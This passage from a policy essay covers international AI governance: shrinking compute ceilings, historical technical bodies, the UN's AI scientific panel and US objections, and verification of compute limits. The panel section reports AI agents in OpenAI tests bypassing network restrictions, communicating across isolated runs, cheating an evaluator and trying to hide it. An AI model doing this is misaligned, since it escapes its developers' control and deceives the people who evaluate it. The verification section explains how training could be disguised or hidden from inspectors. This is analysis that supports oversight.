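How quickly it has to fall is uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports a 2024 estimate, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, which gives a *k* of about 2.7. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, so *k* could be as high as 6.3 or as low as 1.8. The paper also cites an estimate, based on the falling price of reaching fixed scores on three tests, that better algorithms account for about a threefold improvement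 a year in models that anyone can download. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combine results from 38 tests into a single scale of ability and find a faster rate, about sixfold a year, but consider it highly uncertain.

The table uses these rates to show how much compute would later produce the result that took 10^26 FLOP at the start, and so where the treaty's ceiling would have to be.

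| Yearly improvement (*k*) | After two years | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 (slow end of the 2024 estimate) | 3.1 × 10^25 | 5.5 × 10^24 |
| 2.7 (central 2024 estimate) | 1.4 × 10^25 | 7.1 × 10^23 |
| 3 (the example above) | 1.1 × 10^25 | 4.1 × 10^23 |
| 6 (Ho and colleagues) | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^22 |
| 6.3 (fast end of the 2024 estimate) | 2.5 × 10^24 | 9.7 × 10^21 |

At the fastest rates, the ceiling would be close to 10^22 FLOP after five years. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips could do that much computing in about a week. Together, those chips cost around $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors who had started with a few enormous data centres would have to look for equipment that a small company could afford.

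That is probably too pessimistic, because improvements found at a large scale do not always help at a small one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares an earlier estimate that a decade of better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of 22,000 with a factor that could be only 20 for very small training runs, at 10^16 FLOP. A ceiling that stopped runs from growing might therefore slow some efficiency gains. But even at the slowest rate in the table, the compute needed falls by a factor of 18 in five years, so an unchanged ceiling would allow much more capable models than the treaty's drafters had in mind.

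The body could not adjust the number on technical grounds alone, because whether to raise or lower it depends on what it is for. Engineers could agree on every measurement of progress and still not know which to do. Belfield reports that the 10^26 threshold for extra scrutiny is intended to rise over time, so that it continues to affect only a few frontier systems. A ceiling meant to keep a dangerous ability out of reach has to fall over time.

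They could not derive the starting point from measurements either. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) surveys proposals with very different thresholds. In one, only a joint international laboratory could develop models above 10^23 FLOP. It also reports a threshold of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP for a complete prohibition. Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 FLOP as a cautious guess, since nobody knows how much training would make a model dangerous. Lowering the ceiling is governing, even when an engineer does it, because it changes what companies may lawfully do and requires weighing safety against lost benefits.

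### Who lowers the ceiling

**Renegotiation** keeps the decision with governments, because no state is bound by a lower ceiling until it agrees to one. But if talks take five years and *k* is 2.7, companies will by then be able to do legally what would have taken 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP at the start, about 140 times the original ceiling.

A treaty that expired after two years would make governments return to the question before the ceiling had weakened so far. Finke considers a fixed term simple and easy to verify, with good precedents, but points out that developers who expected the treaty to lapse could use the time to prepare for a burst of development. He recommends a fixed period in which a new organisation works out the conditions for safe development, and a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances at four months' notice. The organisation would have real influence over what came next,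 though a state that strongly objected might be able to leave.

**A formula fixed in advance** avoids both delay and discretion. The treaty could require the ceiling to fall to a third of its previous level every year, so a legislature could see every future limit before ratifying the treaty. A government worried about outside authority would find this the most attractive way to keep lowering the ceiling.

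The formula could be badly wrong. If the ceiling fell by a factor of three each year, after five years it could be anywhere from 13 times too strict to 42 times too loose, given the range of the 2024 estimate. Progress may also come in jumps. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to a single design change, the switch from an older type of network to the transformer used in today's language models. A smooth formula would be too strict for years before such a jump and too loose after it.

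States could tie the formula to measured progress instead, but then whoever chose the measure would largely determine the limit. For example, after five years, a ceiling based on the sixfold rate would be 55 times lower than one based on the central 2024 estimate. Finke argues that when conditions for relaxing an agreement are easy to verify, they tend to reflect the actual risk less accurately. A fixed formula has the same weakness.

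**A vote of states** can respond to new evidence, but majority rule brings back the problem of pooling. A veto solves that problem only if the treaty also says what happens when members disagree. If the ceiling stays at 10^26 unless all members vote to lower it, the United States alone can keep it there. If the ceiling instead falls every year unless all members vote to stop it, China or any other member can force a tighter limit on American companies by refusing to vote for a halt. Both treaties require unanimity, but a government that mainly fears outside authority would want the first, and one that mainly fears AI would want the second.

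Delegation to experts would be quickest but would give away the most authority. Scher and colleagues limit that authority. The director-general of their technical body could change the compute thresholds immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the executive council approved it, and each council member would have a veto.

So the United States would be subject to the director's decision for a month at most, which is still long enough to interrupt a hundred-day training run. Most other countries would have less protection, because the council would begin with only the United States and China as members. Kenya, for example, would have to follow a new limit for as long as it lasted, without a vote on it.

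States could also ask experts a narrower question. Finke discusses a council that would judge whether researchers had solved particular technical problems, instead of estimating the overall danger of AI. This leaves the experts less room to impose their own view of acceptable risk. But the treaty might list the wrong problems, and then the experts could apply it faithfully while the danger grew.

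Another approach is to slow efficiency gains so that the ceiling doesn't have to fall as fast. Scher and colleagues would restrict research into better training methods and allow larger training runs to use only techniques on an approved list kept by the technical body. I doubt a government worried about sovereignty would find this easier to accept, since deciding which ideas researchers may use is a much wider power than setting one number.

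None of these options requires the inspectors to set the ceiling, so the reply is right about the inspectorate. A treaty can leave it to observe and report while states or some other institution make the law. But a government that objects to outside authority will care about the whole arrangement, and it gains little from limiting the inspectors' powers if a majority of other states can tighten the limit they check. It can avoid that by insisting on its own consent to every reduction. The limit will then become weaker in practice each year that any member refuses, unless all members have accepted a formula in advance and are willing to live with its mistakes.

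## Bodies limited to science, measurement and standards

An international body that only studied AI would set no ceiling for governments to argue over. Guterres described the idea at the Delhi summit in February 2026 as "Science informs, but humans decide" (Common Dreams, 2026). A technical body that goes no further than voluntary standards requires governments to give up less than any other kind, so their reaction to it is a good test of what they object to. If a government rejects even a panel of scientists, narrowing an inspectorate's mandate will probably not win it over.

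### Whether technical tasks stay technical

The political theorist David Mitrany made the classic case for technical bodies in *A Working Peace System* (1943). He expected plans for a world federation to fail because governments would not give up their sovereignty in general. But he thought they might let a shared agency run one service, such as shipping or disease control, if it had only the powers that service needed. This approach became known as functionalism.

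Mitrany wrote that each task transfers "a slice of sovereignty" to the new agency, and he expected enough of these transfers to change where authority really lay over time. A popular version of functionalism holds instead that technical cooperation leaves sovereignty intact. Mitrany welcomed the change as a way to peace, but a critic who fears a gradual loss of sovereignty could quote the same passage.

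The political scientist Ernst Haas doubted that technical tasks could be kept apart from politics. In *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), he studied the European Coal and Steel Community, which six states founded in 1951 to run a common market in two industries. Free trade in steel achieves little if a country's railways charge more to carry foreign steel, so an authority for steel soon has to deal with freight charges too. Companies and trade unions then start lobbying the authority because it makes the important decisions, and its officials propose solutions that enlarge their own task. Haas called this spillover. By 1957, the same six governments had signed a treaty for a common market in almost everything.

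Enthusiasts for international institutions cite Haas to show that a modest start is worthwhile because cooperation grows, while sceptics cite him to show that a modest start is how governments lose control. Both arguments depend on his prediction, which he came to hold with more reservations than either side usually mentions. He had derived it from industrial democracies with strong interest groups and a central authority that had real powers. When he examined the International Labour Organization in *Beyond the Nation-State* (1964), he found much less spillover. Then President Charles de Gaulle kept French ministers away from the European Council of Ministers for about seven months in 1965 and 1966, partly to prevent more majority voting, and Haas conceded that a determined leader could stop the process.

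Spillover is more likely when a task cannot succeed without policies in related areas, when someone gains from expansion, and when governments find it hard to refuse.

### Telegraphs and weights

Twenty European states founded the International Telegraph Union in Paris in 1865. Until then, a clerk at some frontiers had to write out each telegram and hand it to a colleague on the other side. The union's members agreed on a common code, procedures and charges. They kept control by writing the rules themselves at periodic conferences, with only a small bureau in Bern to handle correspondence and statistics. Any government could also stop a private telegram that it thought dangerous to the state or contrary to its laws.

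The union later took on telephones, radio frequencies and satellite orbits, and became the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), now a UN agency. Governments approved these additions at their own conferences, and the ITU did not gain the power to punish anyone.

The International Telecommunication Union came under the most strain in December 2012, when governments met in Dubai to revise a 1988 treaty on international telecommunications. Its secretary-general, Hamadoun Touré, had promised that the conference would not be about governing the internet. Russia and several Arab states nevertheless proposed giving governments rights over internet names and numbers. They withdrew the proposal, but the final treaty included articles on network security and unsolicited bulk messages, and was accompanied by a non-binding resolution on the internet. The American delegation feared that a rule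 about spam would give governments a reason to examine people's messages. Eighty-nine countries signed the treaty, and 55, including the United States and Britain, did not.

Critics of AI supervision can fairly cite this case. Countries were fighting over the internet in an organisation founded for telegraphs, and its head could not keep his promise because he did not control the agenda. Haas's mechanism partly explains this, since telephone calls and internet traffic had begun to share the same networks. But the attempt mostly failed. The countries that refused to sign stayed under the 1988 rules, and the organisations that ran the internet's addresses carried on as before.

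The ITU is now expanding into AI. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that the ITU's security standards group went from eight work items on AI agents to 25 in a year. In July 2026 the ITU also launched a group on digital identity for people and AI agents, with the backing of 54 governments. The work covers ways to record what an agent did and to suspend it, but it does not give the ITU the authority to suspend an agent itself or to decide who must install the means to do so.

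The Metre Convention of 1875 has been less contentious. Seventeen states, including the United States, created an International Bureau of Weights and Measures near Paris to keep the standard metre and kilogram and to compare national copies with them. In 1921 the members amended the convention to cover electrical and other physical units. It has remained acceptable because no member has to use the metric system. Americans still buy petrol by the gallon, although the US government has defined the pound and the yard in terms of the kilogram and the metre since 1893.

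Governments have had interests to defend even in measurement. The world's official time includes occasional leap seconds, which keep clocks in step with the Earth's rotation. In 2022 the convention's members decided to change the practice by 2035. Russia wanted a later date because its navigation satellites, unlike American GPS satellites, keep a time that includes leap seconds and would need more adjustment. The members settled on a timetable, and nobody spoke of lost sovereignty. Measurement standards are unusually easy to share because a country that disagrees about the kilogram has little to gain by having its own.

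### How aviation standards led to audits

The Chicago Convention of 1944 begins by recognising that every state has complete and exclusive sovereignty over the airspace above its territory. It also created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), whose council adopts safety standards by a two-thirds vote. A state that does not follow a standard can file a "difference", a notice of how its practice differs. Over the high seas, ICAO's rules of the air apply without this exception.

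The arrangement protected states that openly disagreed with a standard. ICAO did not check whether states complied, so the arrangement did little about those that accepted a standard, filed nothing and then failed to apply it.

In 1992, two years after a Colombian airliner crashed near New York, the United States began assessing whether foreign governments supervised their airlines to ICAO's standards. If a government failed, its airlines could not start new services to American airports. Other countries could then choose between American and international assessment. ICAO started voluntary, confidential assessments in the mid-1990s, and in 1998 its members voted to make audits regular and compulsory from 1999. The first audits covered licensing, aircraft operation and airworthiness. Members later extended them to nearly all the safety standards and agreed to publish the results.

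Within a few years, a standards body had begun verifying compliance without any amendment to its founding treaty. Of the older cases, this one gives the critics the most support, because a technical mandate expanded. The expansion followed Haas's logic, since common standards were not much use to passengers when some governments ignored them.

ICAO's auditors cannot ground an airline. Bans come from the United States, the European Union and other governments that control access to their own airports. Member states also voted for the audits. The United States did the most to bring them about, by using access to its market to give other countries a reason to meet voluntary standards. Similarly, if the United States tested foreign AI models and kept out those that failed, other governments might well ask for an international tester.

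### The climate panel

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, reviews published research and may not prescribe policy. Scientists write its full reports, but governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. They decide by consensus, so one delegation can hold up a sentence for hours. The scientists can refuse wording that contradicts the full report.

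Line-by-line approval protects governments from surprises, but it also lets them keep material out of summaries. When governments met in Berlin in April 2014 to approve the summary on cutting emissions, they removed charts that grouped emissions by countries' income. Some middle-income states thought the charts would be used against them in negotiations. The data stayed in the full report, which far fewer people read.

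After almost four decades, the IPCC still only assesses climate science, and its own authority has barely grown. But its findings have helped create pressure for rules. Its first report, in 1990, helped lead to the UN climate convention of 1992, and later reports have informed negotiations over emissions. Governments negotiated the treaties separately and could refuse to join them. Still, a government that doesn't want such rules has a reason to dislike the science before anyone proposes a treaty.

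In January 2026, Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations, including the IPCC. Neither the ITU nor ICAO was on the list. ICAO audits American aviation, while the IPCC cannot recommend policies and needed American consent for every line of its summaries. A body's authority therefore does not explain whether this US government will accept it. Whether the government values the body's work seems a better guide. At the UN, Trump compared warnings about AI with warnings about the climate, which suggests he would group an AI panel with the IPCC.

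### The UN's scientific panel on AI

In September 2024 a UN advisory body recommended a scientific panel on AI, similar to those on climate change and atomic radiation. CSIS notes that the same report proposed a recurring policy dialogue, which would draw on the panel's expertise and work towards a multilateral framework for governing AI. The General Assembly set up both in August 2025.

The founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), gives the panel a narrow task. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any country or employer. They synthesise and analyse existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and publish one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, plus shorter briefs when they see a need. Military AI is outside their remit.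 The resolution gives them no right to enter a laboratory, obtain a company's records or test a model. The Assembly can reconsider the panel's terms in the session that begins in September 2027.

Unlike the IPCC, the panel does not need governments to approve its text. Its findings are "not subject to UN review or approval", according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Scientists generally see that as a strength, but a government worried about outside authority might prefer the IPCC's procedure, which would let it block a sentence about its own companies. The AI panel's caution comes from its own members. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs it with Yoshua Bengio, told reporters that findings needed broad scientific consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster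 than science and regulation* (2026).

On 21 September 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, about the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face during tests at OpenAI. The agents had bypassed network restrictions, communicated between test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. Nobody had directed the individual steps. The brief draws on the two companies' disclosures, wider research and an investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The panel gave no probability for a severe loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. It described practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options, but made no recommendations.

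The panel could write this brief because OpenAI and Hugging Face had published so much. If a company kept a similar incident secret, the panel would have no way to find out. Its lack of investigative power protects secrets and national authority, but it also prevents the panel from reassuring one government about what another's laboratories are doing.

The members also had to make choices within their mandate. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, ask why the panel began with this incident and treated it mainly as a problem of AI agents with the wrong goals. They see a familiar failure of secure design and corporate oversight, and think existing liability law would remedy it better than new technical safeguards. They argue that the brief shifts blame from the company to the model by describing what the agents "tried" to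 do.

This criticism goes a little too far. According to Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, the brief lists failures in "network isolation, credential handling, monitoring, and response". These are ordinary security failures. The brief also discusses liability, as Tucker and his co-authors acknowledge. But they are right that scientists can influence policy without recommending any. Readers will think of research on training methods if they learn that the agents had goals of their own, but of a lawsuit if they learn that a company left its network open.

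The panel's press release also suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of "collective security". At the UN, that phrase calls to mind the Security Council, which can bind states that object. The panel did not propose a body with that power, but a suspicious government would notice the wording.

Others question the members' independence. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reports that the panel has close ties to donors who helped finance the companies it assessed. The founding resolution requires members to disclose financial and other conflicts of interest before and after their appointment. Disclosure lets readers judge possible bias but does not remove it.

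### The vote of February 2026

The General Assembly had adopted the AI panel's founding resolution by consensus, and the United States did not demand a recorded vote on it. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, the United States did demand one that same day on a text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, and cast the only vote against that text.

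The American position had hardened by 12 February 2026, when the General Assembly appointed the panel's members. The US delegation asked for a recorded vote, in which 117 states voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that the American representative, speaking "with sovereignty in mind", objected to the panel "as currently constituted". She called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and competence, and said the UN should keep to its core missions rather than try to "regulate or stifle" important technologies.

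Taken literally, the American objection does not fit the panel, because forty scientists who summarise research cannot regulate anything. The panel's mandate is almost as narrow as an international body's could be, so if a narrow mandate were enough to answer the objection, the panel should have been acceptable.

The Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports further US objections to the panel. Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the US mission, said her government would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence. She also complained that the UN had chosen the members in a "non-transparent way", and said the United States meant to accelerate AI innovation. Guterres said the 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates after independent review by three UN bodies.

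The concern about influence has some basis in how the panel works. Two of its 40 members are American and two are Chinese. The United States therefore has 5% of the seats, despite having about three-quarters of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, and the General Assembly appoints every member by majority vote. But two Chinese experts could not make the panel adopt Beijing's view, especially if its findings need broad consensus. Ukraine had a more specific objection. It supported the panel but abstained because of a Russian member's links to state institutions.

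Fear of drift explains the American vote better than the panel's actual powers do. Under the founding resolution, the panel presents its annual report to the dialogue among governments, and the chairs of the second dialogue, in 2027, are to seek "common understandings on priority areas for international artificial intelligence governance". *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026), which favours a strong UN role, describes the panel and the dialogue as "concrete governance architecture". On the day the panel published its brief, Guterres praised it and drew attention to the Finnish-Norwegian call, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. He was free to do both, and states would still have to agree to any new institution. But a government that opposes AI rules can reasonably conclude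 that the panel's supporters hope it will lead to them.

The vote also shows that a narrow mandate can satisfy many other governments. Iraq, speaking for the G77 and China when the Assembly created the panel, had stressed sovereignty as well as equity and transparency. China and many developing countries then voted for the panel's members. Most states that care about outside interference evidently accepted a panel that only informs, though the state with the most to lose from rules that might follow did not.

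### What the United States joins instead

On 13 February, the day after the vote, the US government announced that it had agreed with other governments on good practice for testing AI. NIST, the American government's institute for measurement and standards, describes the network behind the agreement in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). NIST's AI centre founded the network in November 2024 and its members compare ways of measuring what AI systems can do. The ten members are Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the European Union. NIST's stated aims for taking part include practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

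The network's work is at least as technical as the UN panel's and deals more directly with the models. So the United States does not object to international scientific work on AI in general. The two bodies differ in who belongs and who decides that. The network has no Chinese or Russian member, and the General Assembly has no say in the network's membership.

The network has also become narrower. It began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and in December 2025 its members replaced "safety" in the name with measurement, evaluation and science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says the change refocuses the network on long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain became the network's coordinator. A year is too short to say much about spillover, but so far the network has moved in the opposite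 direction to the one Haas described.

Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who spoke of "innovation sovereignty", drew a similar distinction in June 2026. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* quotes him calling the administration "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". He also saw possible benefits in working with other countries on cyberattacks, threats to physical infrastructure and deepfakes (convincing fake images, audio or video), but said the government had not yet decided how to proceed.

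This leaves room for a technical body that would deal with harms Washington already recognises, and whose members would probably be governments Washington trusts. Such a body could improve testing and spread warnings quickly. It could do little about distrust between the United States and China, because China would be outside it. The two governments' plan to exchange testing methods partly fills that gap without an organisation.

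### A network in place of one overseer

Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, thinks a single supervisory body would be the wrong design even if states agreed to it. His model is the internet, which has no central authority. One organisation develops technical standards, regional registries allocate numbers, and the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) coordinates addresses.

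Komaitis draws a second lesson from internet security. In 1988 a program called the Morris worm disrupted much of the internet, and the response was disorganised. An emergency centre opened in the United States, but it did not become a world authority on cybersecurity. Other countries, companies and universities built their own teams, and from 1990 a forum called FIRST let the teams exchange information. He wants countries to follow the same order with AI, building their own expertise first and then connecting it. National institutes would test models, investigate incidents and challenge companies' claims. Common standards would make a test in London comparable with one in Nairobi.

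He argues that digital sovereignty includes the ability to decide how a country uses AI, and that a government lacks this ability if it depends on companies or foreigners for all its evidence. A researcher in Nairobi might also notice a problem with a local language that an American tester would miss. A network of this kind would strengthen domestic sovereignty without placing any authority above the state.

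The weights and measures treaty offers a precedent that Komaitis doesn't use. Since 1999, national measurement institutes have had an arrangement to recognise one another's calibration certificates. Several laboratories first measure the same object and compare results, which gives each evidence that the others are competent. AI institutes could similarly test the same model separately and compare results, although a model's behaviour varies more than the mass of a metal cylinder.

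Sceptics would add to Komaitis's history that, until 2016, ICANN performed its central task under a contract with the US Department of Commerce. A network with no overseer can therefore still give one country a privileged position. Several governments resented the US role, which is one reason they raised internet governance at the ITU conference in Dubai.

That problem would be worse for AI because, as Komaitis himself says, the technology is far more concentrated. An institute in Nairobi can test an American model only if the company provides access and the US government permits it. In June 2026, after the US order against foreign users, Anthropic suspended its most advanced models for 18 days, according to Biometric Update. During that time, no network of testers could have examined them from abroad through ordinary access.

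He proposes controlled access and accreditation for institutes that handle the most advanced systems. Whoever decided which institutes qualify would have a modest central authority, and controlling it would be valuable if accreditation became the only way to see a model.

### A threshold that favours somebody

All of these bodies rely on the idea that governments can leave technical choices to specialists because those choices are politically neutral. The US government does not believe that its competitors' technical choices are neutral. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, as quoted by Nextgov, it complained of Chinese companies "attempting to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance".

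A definition can favor one country even when every measurement is correct. Suppose a standards body has to decide which models need outside testing before release. An American company has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and lets customers use it only over the internet. A Chinese company has trained a model that anyone can download, using 6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is a fifth as much, the same as the ratio of China's share of the largest supercomputers to the American share. The body could choose among three definitions, two of which use thresholds from existing laws. California's law on frontier models applies above 10^26 FLOP, and the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25.

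| Models that need outside testing | American model | Chinese model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with more than 10^26 FLOP | Yes | No |
| Trained with more than 10^25 FLOP | Yes | Yes |
| Available for anyone to download | No | Yes |

Each definition has a sound technical basis. Compute is fairly easy to count and roughly indicates how capable a model is. Downloadable models deserve attention because nobody can recall them and users can remove their safeguards. But China would benefit from the first definition and the United States from the third, and each country's experts could defend the definition that favors it without saying anything false.

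Insurers and public purchasers often require compliance with voluntary standards, and trade law can give those standards further weight. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, a member that regulates a product must normally base its rules on the relevant international standard, unless that standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for the member's purpose. The agreement covers goods, so it is doubtful that it applies to a model people use over the internet. But for a robot or a medical device that contains AI, a voluntary standard could limit what a national regulator may lawfully require.

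The body could avoid much of this by publishing the measurements without the label. It would report how much compute each model used, how it scored on agreed tests and whether people can download it, and each government would set its own rule. Specialists would still choose the tests, as they choose which incidents to study. But a government that disliked the choice could commission other tests and apply its own rule without having to persuade anyone else.

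## How much an AI inspectorate would need to see

A technical body can publish how much compute a model used if the company supplies the figure, but an inspectorate has to check whether the figure is true, because the company or its government may be lying. How much states give up by admitting inspectors therefore depends on where the inspectors may go and what they may look at. Inspectors could, at least in principle, enforce a ceiling on very large training runs while seeing little of what companies most want to hide. They would need to see much more to enforce rules about how people use AI or do research on it.

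### The size of a forbidden run

Suppose again that a treaty forbids any training run of more than 10^26 FLOP. At 40% of its maximum speed of about 10^15 operations a second, an H100 chip does

0.4 × 10^15 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP

a day. Reaching the ceiling then takes about 2.9 million chip-days, or 29,000 chips running for 100 days. At 30% of maximum speed a company would need 39,000 chips, and at 50% only 23,000. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, put the power draw of 10,000 such chips at about 10 megawatts (MW). The run would therefore need about 29 MW, roughly the average demand of 24,000 American homes.

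To check the ceiling, inspectors need to know where clusters of this size are, how many chips each contains, and how long those chips spend on each kind of work. They can do this without seeing the model's weights (its parameters), training data or code, which a rival would most like to steal.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four checks. Inspectors confirm that each company has declared its computing accurately and that the declared work obeys the rules. They also confirm that known data centres did no other large computing work, and that there are no large data centres inspectors don't know about. The last check takes inspectors beyond the companies that cooperate, so it largely determines how far they have to look.

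### Finding the chips

An inspectorate can track chips from the factory or search for the buildings that hold them. Tracking chips is easier because few companies make them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. A registry would record each chip as it left the factory, then its later owners and locations. Inspectors would visit a random sample of the registered chips to confirm the entries.

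Chips could also report their own location. A chip would send signed replies to servers in several places, and the delay would show roughly how far the chip was from each server. Scher and Thiergart point out that this fails if the owner can extract the secret key the chip signs with, because another device could then answer in its place.

A registry is a fairly mild intrusion for most countries, since the close monitoring happens at a few factories. But it does little about chips already sold. Using data from the research institute Epoch AI, Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which 15.7 million have a known corporate owner. They expect further research to identify the owners of many of the rest, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. That would be enough for 34 clusters of 29,000 chips, although they are probably scattered among many owners.

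Searching for data centre buildings works best for large sites. A site with 10,000 chips needs large cooling equipment that looks odd on a fairly small building. One program for classifying satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW in its test and missed all four of the smaller ones. A 29 MW site would stand out, but a developer could keep each site below 10 MW by doing the same computing over a year on 7,900 chips, or by dividing it among three sites.

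Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10 MW figure comes from a single study using public information, and that intelligence agencies may do better. But they also think a determined government might hide even a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Inspectors can use satellite images without the country's permission. Electricity records could also help, but inspectors would need the power companies' cooperation, and cryptocurrency mines and some factories, like AI clusters, draw steady power day and night.

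### Finding out what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know about a data centre, they can visit it, count the chips and install cameras to check that nobody moves the chips. Scher and Thiergart think this could begin immediately. The visits would reveal the size and layout of the site, but inspectors couldn't tell by looking whether a chip was training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

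An inspectorate may be able to tell from a chip's electricity use whether it is training a model or running a finished one (inference). Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the power going into a single Nvidia H200 chip ten million times a second. From five-second recordings, their software distinguished training from inference and from work unrelated to AI with 97% accuracy on previously unseen models. They also tried four ways of disguising training as inference. For three of the four, an improved detector still caught at least 99% of the training, even though the disguise was new to it.

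This is encouraging, but the test covered one chip, not a data centre. If the same error rate held for 29,000 chips, a single check would misread about 870 of them, though repeated checks should remove many of these errors. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports a harder problem. Five kinds of work that were not training all scored as training because their power use rose and fell in a similar rhythm, and two of the three detection rules recognised one real type of training only about half the time. After a false alarm, a company would have to show inspectors more to clear itself, so a crude sensor that reveals very little can lead to a more intrusive visit.

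Training below the ceiling is legal, so a sensor that detects training proves a violation only at a site whose owner promised to do none. Scher and Thiergart suggest enforcing that promise in hardware by wiring chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. Answering questions in text needs little outside traffic, but a large training run needs a great deal. Inspectors would have to check the cables but would not need to see any code.

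At a site that does train models, inspectors could repeat part of the work:

1. During training, the company regularly saves a copy of the model and records the data and code it used since the last copy.
2. It gives inspectors a cryptographic commitment to each record, a short code that reveals nothing about the contents but would no longer match if anyone changed them.
3. Inspectors choose some intervals at random.
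4. A computer that both sides trust starts from one saved copy, repeats the training, and checks that the result is close to the next copy.
5. Power meters or other sensors show whether the declared work accounts for nearly all of the chips' time.

Random checks are good at catching large violations. Suppose a company has 300,000 chips and secretly uses 29,000 of them for a forbidden run. To hide this, it has to make false declarations about roughly a tenth of its chip time. If inspectors repeat *n* randomly chosen pieces of work, and repetition always exposes a false declaration, their chance of catching the company is

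1 − 0.9^*n*

which passes 95% at 29 repetitions. With a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, the secret run would need only 290 chips, about a thousandth of the total, and inspectors would have to repeat some 3,000 pieces to be equally confident. Repetition will not always expose a lie, either. Baker and colleagues warn that a company might be able to fake records of training that never happened, and the tests against such fakes are unfinished.

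Inspectors can also interview employees. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini, and a project on that scale would be hard to keep secret. Baker and colleagues propose letting employees see, in confidence, some of what their employer has told the inspectors. Staff would meet inspectors regularly, so a meeting alone would not mark anyone as an informer. A government could still choose a small, loyal team, and it will need fewer people as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

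Baker and colleagues combine these methods into six layers: security features in the chips, devices that record network traffic, sensors that measure such things as power, whistleblowers, interviews, and national intelligence. Each layer could verify compliance by itself if it worked fully. With several layers, a cheat would have to defeat them all, and the people who tampered with a sensor might reveal it. Baker and colleagues list the problems to be solved but give no dates. Scher and Thiergart estimate some development times, as do Harack, Trager and colleagues in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025).

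| Method | What outsiders would learn | How soon it could work |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns chips and where they are | Inspectors can count and check chips now; location reports from chips need better security |
| Satellite images | The building and its cooling equipment | Now, for large sites |
| On-site inspection | Number, type and layout of chips | Immediately, if the host agrees (Scher and Thiergart) |
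| Power sensors and network recorders | Patterns of power use or traffic, or only a verdict if the analysis stays on site | Perhaps several months for some devices (Harack and colleagues); under two years for one tamper-resistant design (Scher and Thiergart); the analysis has unsolved problems |
| New security features in chips | Potentially everything a chip does, though the design should release only a verdict | Several years, because companies must design and sell new chips (Harack and colleagues) |
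| Repeating sampled work | A verdict, although the trusted computer handles weights, data and code | After years of research, like most technical methods (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | What staff know about an agreed list of questions | With little preparation (Baker and colleagues) |
| National intelligence | Whatever a foreign service can discover | Already in use, without the host's consent |

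Harack and colleagues judge that nobody could verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today, but that states could after five years of serious effort. Most of the methods that are ready now depend on human visitors and informants. A government that wanted an agreement quickly would therefore have to accept more people on its territory than if it waited for discreet monitoring devices.

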